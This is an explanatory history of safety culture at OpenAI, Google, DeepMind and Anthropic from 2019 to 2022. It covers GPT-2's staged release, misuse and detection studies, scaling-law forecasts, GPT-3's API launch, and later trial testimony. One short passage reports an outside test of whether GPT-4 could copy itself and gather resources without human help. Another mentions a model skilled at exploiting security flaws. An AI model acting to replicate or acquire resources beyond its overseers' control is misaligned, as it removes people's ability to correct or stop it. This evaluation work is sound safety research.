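# Safety culture inside frontier AI labs before ChatGPT, 2019 to 2022

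## The laboratories, the models and the evidence

An organisation's safety culture is the set of habits by which its people notice dangers, raise them and weigh them against its other goals. At frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time, those habits formed mostly out of public view. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was the first computer program most people had encountered that could hold a sensible conversation. By then employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic had been using comparable systems for months, and some of them for nearly three years. The four labs had also had to decide whether to publish, sell, delay or withhold what they had built. Nine of those decisions, all from 2019 to 2022, left enough of a record to examine.

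### What a language model is

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next. Researchers call the pieces tokens; a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Given the words "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "Tuesday" a very low one. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind's paper on a model named Gopher, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such guesses:

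P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. To produce text, the program picks a likely next token, adds it and repeats. Many tasks can be framed as continuing a text. For example, the best continuation of a question is its answer, and the best continuation of half a computer program is the other half.

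The models in these cases are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The network predicts the next token in a real text, and a procedure measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size, and Gopher has 280 billion, compared with 1.5 billion for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 175 billion for its GPT-3. Developers don't write a model's abilities in by hand, so they don't know exactly what it can do until someone tries it.

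A second stage of training turns the raw predictor into something people want to use. As OpenAI described it for ChatGPT, people ranked several answers to the same message, a separate model learned to predict their rankings, and further training made the chatbot more likely to give answers that would rank well. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Insiders knew first in large part because of the order of these stages. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the raw and finished versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the model already had the abilities those questions measured when the first stage ended. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but the public did not get it until March 2023 because OpenAI still had to work on the model's behaviour, test it and build a product.

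Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI's staff forecast its final error using scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. The forecast was accurate, even though it came from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. In the report describing the forecast, they acknowledged that some abilities were much harder to predict. Insiders in these years therefore had a good estimate of a model's average error, but they knew about particular abilities only if testers had happened to try them.

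ChatGPT shows how wide the gap could get between what a lab had built and what it had made public. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from a series called GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022. AIwire (2022) noted that December that the company had never announced GPT-3.5, though some paying customers had been using closely related models under other names since the spring. GPT-4 had finished training about three months before ChatGPT's release. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in roughly the top tenth.

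### The four laboratories

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and nine others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, with Microsoft as the main investor. It grew from roughly a hundred employees that year to somewhat under four hundred by the end of 2022. Its stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In its 2018 Charter, it put the safety of such systems ahead of winning a race to build them.

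Google, founded in 1998 and owned by the holding company Alphabet, had well over 100,000 employees, a tiny fraction of whom worked on language models. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, the network design behind all the models discussed here, in 2017. The company's 2018 AI Principles committed it to testing for safety and avoiding unfair bias, language that reflected the concerns of a company that already had billions of users.

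Alphabet also owned DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014. Between 2019 and 2022 it had about a thousand staff and still operated under its own leadership, separately from Google's research teams. Like OpenAI, it openly aimed to build AGI. Its founders had long worried about the consequences, and in 2011 Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century.

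A group of senior people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, the newest of the labs, in San Francisco in 2021. It had only dozens of employees for most of 2021 and 2022. Its founders, employees and outside investors owned it, and it had no parent company. It called itself a safety company, and its founders believed that safety research required training their own frontier models, so it competed with the other labs from the start.

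The table lists the models that matter most for the cases. The labs often did not disclose training dates, so "by" marks the latest possible date.

| Model | Lab | Parameters | Trained | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | By February 2019 | Announcement and small version February 2019; full model November 2019 |
| Meena | Google | 2.6 billion | By January 2020 | Paper January 2020; model never |
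| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | By May 2020 | Paper May 2020; access for approved customers from June 2020 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | Paper December 2021; model never |
| LaMDA | Google | Up to 137 billion | By May 2021 | Announcement May 2021; limited demonstration August 2022 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Underlying model early 2022 | 30 November 2022 |
| Early Claude | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Around mid-2022 | March 2023 |
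| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | August 2022 | March 2023 |

"Public" can mean several things here. Rival researchers could learn from a paper what was possible, but it gave ordinary people nothing to use. OpenAI offered GPT-3 over the internet, so customers could use the model while OpenAI kept it on its own computers and could cut them off. Publishing a model's parameters, as OpenAI eventually did with the full GPT-2, cannot be undone.

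### What staff meant by safety

People in all four labs said they cared about safety, and they could mean quite different things by it.

One meaning is misuse, where somebody deliberately uses the model to do harm, for instance to mass-produce propaganda or help with a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the company's reason for holding back the full GPT-2.

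Another risk is unintended harm in ordinary use, through bias or falsehood. Rae and colleagues found that Gopher associated "receptionist" more with women and "sheriff" more with men. Larger models were more likely to respond to toxic prompts with toxic text, but also better at recognising it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* points out that invented facts can become more dangerous as a model gets more accurate, because users stop checking.

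The last is loss of control, in which a very capable system acts in ways its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. In 2022 this was mostly a worry about later models. Still, OpenAI had an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, run a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet.

Suppose a lab has finished a chatbot that writes fluently but sometimes makes things up. One employee wants to hold it back until it does so less often, because people will believe what it invents. A second worries about losing control of far stronger systems in ten years, and wants to release the chatbot now, while mistakes do little harm and there is time to learn from them. A third has the same long-term worry but wants to keep the chatbot quiet, because a successful launch would show every rival what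 is worth building and leave everybody less time for testing. None of the three is careless, and the last two agree about the danger but disagree about a factual question, which is whether what a lab learns from a release outweighs how much the release speeds up everyone else. In 2022 nobody had good data on that.

The labs' own papers contain traces of this disagreement. In its documentation for Gopher, DeepMind ruled out making the model public and warned against building applications on it without further work on safety and fairness. OpenAI, writing about GPT-4, included "learning from deployment" among the aims it had to balance when it released a model. But it also listed "acceleration" among GPT-4's risks, meaning the danger that a launch makes competitors hurry.

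### The evidence and its weaknesses

Documents from the time are usually the best guide to what someone believed on a given day, because the writer did not know how things would turn out. But people write memos to persuade, and somebody later chooses which ones the public sees. Much of the private correspondence about OpenAI became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, described how OpenAI's lawyers used private texts and emails to portray Musk as hungry for power and as an early supporter of the for-profit plan. Even if these messages are genuine, they may have been selected because they suited the defence.

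Company papers report how a model scored, but almost never who objected to releasing it or who overruled the objection. Companies also withhold information for mixed reasons. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training method, so readers can't tell how much each reason mattered.

Witnesses who lie under oath risk a perjury charge, and opposing lawyers can cross-examine them. Nearly all the sworn testimony about OpenAI comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of abandoning the nonprofit mission that his donations had funded and of profiting from the change. Two claims went to trial, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses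 all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he had given $38 million. He sought up to $150 billion for the nonprofit, the removal of both men and the dismantling of the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had backed a for-profit arm, that his money came without conditions, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide, unanimously, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, along with a related claim against Microsoft. She saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and, as Fortune (2026) reported, had been ready to dismiss on the spot. The verdict form, reproduced by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors addressed only the time limit, so there is no finding on whether anyone betrayed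 OpenAI's mission or which witnesses were telling the truth. The trial did produce three weeks of testimony and, by the count of The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), hundreds of pieces of evidence. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and no ruling had emerged by early December 2026.

The witnesses contradicted each other, mainly over Sam Altman's honesty, as *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported. Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that the board removed Altman in 2023 over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board that year accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever then signed a letter calling for Altman's return,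 which he said he did to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman denied being dishonest.

All the witnesses had at least their reputations at stake. Altman and Musk also had a great deal of money at stake, because OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios judged in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* that neither side had offered a reassuring story about how to govern AI. The testimony on safety is also incomplete, because lawyers ask about what the legal claims require and the judge excluded existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, from the trial. Much of what witnesses said about Altman's candour concerned 2023, so it bears only indirectly on decisions from 2019 to 2022.

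Anonymous sources fill some of that gap, and the books and magazine investigations of 2025 and 2026 rely heavily on them. Sources have decent reasons to stay anonymous. Many people who saw these decisions still work in the industry or own shares in the companies, and for years, until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements never to criticise it. But readers cannot see an anonymous source's motive or tell whether two similar accounts come from the same person, so an anonymous claim deserves much more weight when a document or a named witness supports it.

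Founders' later recollections need the most caution because they now know that ChatGPT was a huge success. They can present a decision to hold a model back in 2022 as principle, or a decision to release one as foresight, and may sincerely have forgotten their doubts. Altman told the court that his co-founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, and that Musk said it should perhaps pass to his children. The story may well be accurate, but Altman was a defendant recalling a conversation from some eight or nine years earlier, about the man who was suing him.

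## GPT-2 in 2019: a language model released in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model on about 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and other users had upvoted at least a little. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more, though it often needed a few tries. OpenAI estimated that about half the attempts were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

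Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), who built GPT-2, also found that it could do some tasks nobody had trained it for. On a test of answering questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples. The team had trained the model in four sizes, and results across tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of size:

score ≈ a + b × log(number of parameters)

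Here a and b are constants that differ from task to task. If the relation holds, each tenfold increase in model size adds about the same amount to the score. Anyone at OpenAI who expected the trend to continue could therefore guess what a much larger model might do.

### What the announcement contained

Along with the paper, OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, about a twelfth of the full model's size. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI also let a few news outlets try a demonstration.

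OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 maliciously, for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. It did not estimate how likely any of these uses were or suggest that GPT-2 might escape human control. It called the partial release an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who did so at first and give the field some time to discuss publication.

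OpenAI did not call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", although people have attributed those words to it ever since. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) opens with the phrase, in quotation marks, as OpenAI's own declaration. The misquotation matters because it makes a hedged decision sound like a firm judgment, which looked much sillier once the model was released and nothing terrible had happened.

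The phrase came back in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In June the company put a model of the same class on general sale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, recalled that Anthropic had at first deemed it too dangerous to release. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus called both episodes the same routine of "scare, hype, release" and noted that several people who signed the GPT-2 announcement later moved to Anthropic.

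But the two cases rest on very different evidence. The Decoder noted that Anthropic could point to thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system. In February 2019 OpenAI had impressive text samples and a list of possible harms.

### Who made the decision

OpenAI did not say in the announcement who had decided to withhold the model. Seven people signed the announcement. Four worked in research: Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, the paper's lead authors; Ilya Sutskever; and Dario Amodei, the research director, who later left to co-found Anthropic. Jack Clark, the policy director, and Miles Brundage were on the policy team. Dario Amodei's sister Daniela also signed.

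The policy team made most of the public case. On the day of the announcement, Clark, Brundage and their colleague Amanda Askell defended the decision on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in an episode titled *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Brundage said that labs had held back results before, but he thought it was new to do so explicitly because of possible misuse, and to say so openly in the hope of establishing a norm. Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI* credits him with helping to devise the release strategy, and The Decoder says Clark handled the communications.

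The later author lists suggest the same thing. When OpenAI updated its announcement in May, Brundage's name came first. Radford and Wu also signed it, but Sutskever and the two Amodeis did not. The long report on the delay, published in August, lists its authors in order of contribution, beginning with Irene Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and Askell.

Most likely, the research leaders agreed to hold the model back, and the policy team worked out how to do it and ran the process. But the signatures don't show who first proposed the idea or who could have vetoed it. Brockman and Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, both commented on drafts, so people above both teams knew about the decision. The signatories did not mention any objections from colleagues. Radford, Wu and Sutskever signed the same announcement as the future founders of Anthropic and stayed at OpenAI after those founders left.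 Marcus leaves the three out of his account, in which the future founders were pursuing a plan of their own.

### Four releases in nine months

In February, OpenAI gave no release schedule and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing successively larger versions of the model and watching how people used them between releases.

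| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The research paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four models and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the delay and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI at first counted 117, 345 and 762 million parameters in the three smaller models, so older accounts give those figures. It released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

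At each stage OpenAI compared the next model with what other people already had or could soon build. In May it argued that the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full one, and that many groups could already train something similar. In August it said it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million model changed its mind. By November other organisations had released larger models, so the final wait was doing little to limit access to the technology. OpenAI mentioned those releases as background and said it had kept to its original plan so that the community would have one complete example of a staged release to study.

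Staged release did not become standard. According to The Decoder, the industry came to prefer testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. The term stayed in use with a looser meaning, which a post titled *Staged release* criticizes.

### What OpenAI learned during the delay

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) collected the evidence. OpenAI had partnered with four outside institutions. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's writing, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text written by GPT-2.

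Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain began with samples that a person had picked as the most readable. In one group of readers, 72% judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine New York Times articles. Hand-picking is realistic for a small propaganda operation but not for mass-produced spam, so they ran a second study without it. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all continuing the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the sum to a range of 1 to 10.

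| Model | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The medium model did significantly worse than the other two, whose scores did not differ significantly. The largest model's advantage came mainly from its best stories. Some readers noticed nonsense (one complained of a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two nuclear wars), but many explained errors away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none of them wrote that a machine might be the author.

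OpenAI took the small gap between its two largest models as a reason to release the largest. That is a sensible way to judge how much extra harm the last release would do, but it depends on the earlier decision to publish the 774-million-parameter model. Once that model was public, the significant increase from the medium model to the larger ones no longer counted against release. Each small step in a series can look harmless in this way even if the total increase is considerable.

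The results on detection were less reassuring. A simple classifier that counted words and pairs of words could tell the smallest model's output from human writing 88% of the time, but the full model's only 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A better detector, built on another neural network, reached about 95%, which OpenAI did not consider good enough to use alone. For example, if a website received a million posts a day, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was wrong about 5% of each kind would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so only about one flagged post in six would be machine-written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

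Researchers at Middlebury trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, which were white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The models quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary and mostly produced text consistent with its views. GROVER, an existing detector, did much worse on this text than on ordinary GPT-2 output, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. The researchers therefore concluded that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from a single network would justify suspicion. Their detection test used a small sample, and they showed only that misuse was possible, not that anyone was doing it.

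The partners' contract required them to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and to get its approval before publishing, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Kreps, McCain and the Middlebury researchers also co-authored OpenAI's report. The partners' work was therefore not an independent audit, although that does not make their results wrong, and some of the results were unwelcome.

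OpenAI's staff looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly with little technical understanding, but no sign that anyone had written code to do so. The discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the launch had prompted it, which would mean that OpenAI's warning about misuse had alerted some potential misusers to the possibility.

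The staff acknowledged that their search could miss well-funded groups, particularly those working for governments, because such groups do not plan on public forums. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The search was also limited because the public had only the smaller versions for most of the nine months. It supports the modest conclusion that amateurs were not rushing to weaponise the models they could get.

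### The objections

Many machine-learning researchers disliked the decision from the start. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recalled at the end of the year that these researchers saw it as a deliberate attempt to attract press attention, while people working on AI policy were largely positive about it.

The charge of hype is partly right. On the podcast, Clark compared OpenAI to a lawn mower company that leads its press campaign with "we've made a slightly leaky mower". The team expected journalists to welcome a story about risks and hoped it would improve public discussion. So they did seek publicity by talking about the danger. It is harder to say whether they did it to promote OpenAI. The company had no language model to sell in February 2019, but it did want staff, and it ended its description of the release strategy by saying that it was hiring.

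Critics also complained that withholding the model damaged open science, since outsiders could not check OpenAI's results or build on them. OpenAI's answer was the paper, the smaller models, the published samples and the partnerships. But the partnerships covered only four organizations, and each agreement took long negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that private sharing could disadvantage researchers who lacked the computing power to train such models themselves. The researchers behind GROVER, a model that generates fake news, argued that releasing strong generators helps defenders because the generator is also a good detector. OpenAI agreed that release helps defenders but replied that it helps attackers as well, and its own best detector was a different kind of network from GPT-2.

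The most damaging objection was that others could build the model themselves. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, called the work "very easily replicable" and doubted that the staged release had been much use, except perhaps as a precedent. The cost of training GPT-2 supports her point. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated it at about $43,000 in a January 2026 post, which the developer Simon Willison reproduced. That is a lot for a hobbyist but trivial for a government or a company. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

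### Connor Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the people who tried to replicate GPT-2. In June 2019 he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model of the same size. He had taught himself machine learning in his spare time, and he spent around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. Google provided the computing power, which was the expensive part, for free through a research programme that didn't require him to have formal qualifications. He promised to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

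After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private. He then found that it performed much worse than the original. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) compared the two models on three standard texts using a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, where lower is better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had published, though he believed he knew what was wrong and could fix it easily. He still declined to release it, partly because somebody might use it to build a better one more quickly, and partly because releasing it would weaken his argument for restraint, which he said did not depend on how good the model was.

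Both sides can cite this episode as evidence. A student got alarmingly far with borrowed hardware, but the details OpenAI had left out of its paper may have made his model considerably worse. A conversation finally persuaded him to stop, an approach that works only with people willing to talk. Later that summer, in *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter replication and argued that OpenAI's delay made sense only if such models were hard to reproduce. The public therefore had a model of that size before OpenAI released the original.

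Clark came to think the delay had backfired. In a 2024 essay in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he wrote that he suspected a plain release would have led to fewer copies, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

### GPT-2 itself, or what would follow it

OpenAI and Brundage, who had left the company by then, later disagreed about the reason for the caution. In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI attributed its handling of GPT-2 to a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Brundage wrote, in posts Nolan quoted, that no part of the decision had depended on AGI arriving suddenly, and that the gradual release was an early form of the approach OpenAI now claimed to favour. He suspected the company of making caution look foolish so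 that it could keep releasing products.

Brundage had his own work to defend, and OpenAI had its current release policy. But the podcast from launch day in February 2019, recorded years before their 2025 argument, supports Brundage. He said in it that the idea of AI being no big deal until it suddenly becomes a huge one was antiquated, and that evidence was mounting for "a more sort of gradual world".

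Staff may have been thinking about later models as well as GPT-2. Clark wrote that when they looked at GPT-2 they also saw "all the successors to it" that more computing power would produce. He wrote this after ChatGPT, as a co-founder of Anthropic, and used the recollection to support an argument against justifying strict regulation with imagined future risks. But the logarithmic trend in the 2019 paper shows that the team had grounds for such a forecast at the time. OpenAI also wrote in the original announcement that it expected its safety concerns about publishing to grow and wanted the decision to serve as a case study.

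OpenAI's researchers also worried about GPT-2 itself. In November, Solaiman and colleagues reported that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought", which suggests they had once expected those threats soon. Clark conceded in 2024 that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its list of misuses. He wrote that everything on the list did eventually happen, but mostly years later and with much better systems. He thought the most disruptive use was one OpenAI had missed, the production of cheap, low-quality text for money.

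OpenAI's staff knew a good deal about what GPT-2 could write and had sound reasons to expect stronger models, but they were mostly guessing about the harm GPT-2 would do. Nine months of staged releases, contracts and forum monitoring is hard to justify by the dangers of a model this weak. It makes more sense as practice for successors, which the staff expected to come gradually. When GPT-3 came in 2020, OpenAI sold access to it instead of releasing it in stages.

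## GPT-3 in 2020: forecasts from scaling and the decision to sell access

OpenAI described GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, in a paper in late May 2020. Training it probably cost several million dollars, a lot for a single model at the time. OpenAI's leaders could justify the expense partly because their researchers had worked out scaling laws, which let them roughly forecast how well a larger model would predict text.

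### Forecasting a bigger model

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the method in January 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models, ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on text it had not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that was always certain of the right token would have a loss of zero.

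The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep and narrow or shallow and wide, made little difference. Size made a lot. Given enough data and training time, the loss closely followed this formula:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers. The exponent α is about 0.076. The constant N_c is about 8.8 × 10¹³ and depends on how the researchers divided text into tokens. Each doubling of N lowers the loss by about 5%, because 2^−0.076 is about 0.95.

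To compare a model of GPT-2's size with one of GPT-3's, divide one loss by the other. N_c cancels out:

L(175 billion) / L(1.5 billion) = (1.5 / 175)^0.076 ≈ 0.70

The loss should therefore fall by about 30%, from roughly 2.30 to 1.60. These losses mean that the smaller model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 10%, and the larger one about 20%.

This is a best case, because the formula assumes that neither data nor training time runs short. Kaplan and his colleagues had a separate formula for a limited computing budget, with an exponent of about 0.050. OpenAI used very roughly a hundred times as much computing for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, which would lower the loss by only about a fifth under that formula. GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times larger than any model they had measured, and they warned that the improvement had to flatten eventually.

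*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, reported that the trend of performance improving with scale largely continued, with perhaps a slight departure from that trend.

The scaling work also suggested that a lab with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.4 times larger but use only about 1.9 times as much data. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3.

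### What the forecast left out

The scaling formula predicts a language model's loss, but it doesn't predict how well the model will do the tasks customers buy it for, such as summarising a contract or writing a program.

Several of the people behind the scaling laws, including Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, later wrote about this gap at Anthropic. As Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out, a model's average performance can improve smoothly while a particular ability appears quite suddenly. They compared it to the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than a given day. Their clearest example uses OpenAI's own results for adding three-digit numbers:

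| Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | Less than 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

Anyone who had tested only the smaller models would have concluded that they couldn't add.

Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring, which counts a sum as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each of three digits right 20% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 0.8% of the time (0.2³). At 43% per digit, it gets 8% of answers right, and at 93%, it gets 80%. Fairly steady improvement in the digits would therefore look like a sudden jump in the answers. The jump still matters to someone deciding whether to release a model, because users need the whole answer.

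A harder problem is that a lab may not think to test for an ability, and so may not learn that its model has it. Ganguli and his colleagues tested models on a task they believed no language model should do: predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Using records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, they gave models of various sizes a few examples and short descriptions of defendants, and asked for predictions. Nobody had trained the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, to do this, but it was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring algorithm. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

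### How close staff thought AGI was

OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. In *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, a profile for MIT Technology Review, Karen Hao (2020) reported that half the lab bet it was likely within 15 years. The estimates differed widely, and staff mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond.

This number is limited evidence because the voters had chosen to work at a company whose purpose was to build AGI, so they were hardly neutral. The vote also can't show whether GPT-3 changed anyone's mind, since Hao's profile came out in February 2020, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), about three months before OpenAI published the model.

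The expectation that AGI was perhaps 15 years away helps explain how staff could take GPT-3 very seriously without thinking it was especially dangerous. On that view, GPT-3 was an early step towards AGI, and the habits the company formed for handling such models mattered more than GPT-3 itself. People who agreed on that could still disagree about which habits to form.

### The risks OpenAI published

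In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI's researchers listed possible misuses of language models, including misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent academic essays, abuse of legal and governmental processes, and pretexting, in which a fraudster invents a story to win someone's trust. They called it "a concerning milestone" that GPT-3 could produce several paragraphs that readers found hard to distinguish from human writing, because many of these activities need people who can write well.

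OpenAI's researchers did not think the danger of misuse was immediate. Since GPT-2's release they had monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud, and had found less experimentation than in 2019 and no successful use. For better-resourced groups, such as those working for governments, they consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in operations. The analysts thought language models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they were better than existing methods and their output was hard to control. Even a disinformation bot that made sense 99% of the time would still need a person to catch the other 1% of its output.

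That reasoning was awkward for a company about to sell the model, because paying customers also want output that is reliable and easy to control. The researchers expected that the field would eventually produce reliable, controllable models and that malicious users would find them more interesting. OpenAI later trained GPT-3 to follow instructions better, and its researchers acknowledged in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that this also made the models easier to misuse.

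In tests for bias, GPT-3 was more likely to continue a phrase such as "The detective was a" with a male word than a female one for 83% of 388 occupations. The average logarithm of the ratio between the female and male probabilities was −1.11, which means that male words were typically about three times as likely. When "competent" was added before the occupation, the average became −2.14, or more than eight times as likely. "Terrorism" was among the 40 words that GPT-3 most favoured in text about Islam compared with text about other religions.

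The GPT-3 paper's discussion of social effects covers misuse, bias and energy use, but not loss of control, which some staff worried about in private.

### Why OpenAI sold access

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers through an application programming interface (API). The service began as a private beta, so people had to apply for access. Early users included the education company Quizlet, the forum Reddit and researchers at the Middlebury Institute, which had also studied GPT-2.

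OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model. First, the revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, large models were expensive and difficult to run, so most small businesses could not have used a published copy. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse. Because it could not predict all the applications, "it feels inherently safer" to widen access gradually than to publish something it could never take back. OpenAI updated its explanation that September, but VentureBeat's launch report, *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, quotes the same safety argument, so the company did not add it afterwards.

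OpenAI was right that selling access gave it more control over misuse than publishing the model would have. It could review each application before it went live, monitor its use and cut off a customer. It could do none of this with GPT-2 after publishing the full model in November 2019. OpenAI also said that open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of any text they like, were especially easy to misuse.

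But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep the model on its own servers, since this let it charge for each use. A company interested only in money would have done the same, so the choice of an API doesn't show how much weight OpenAI gave to safety. OpenAI also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying technology, which was much more than API access.

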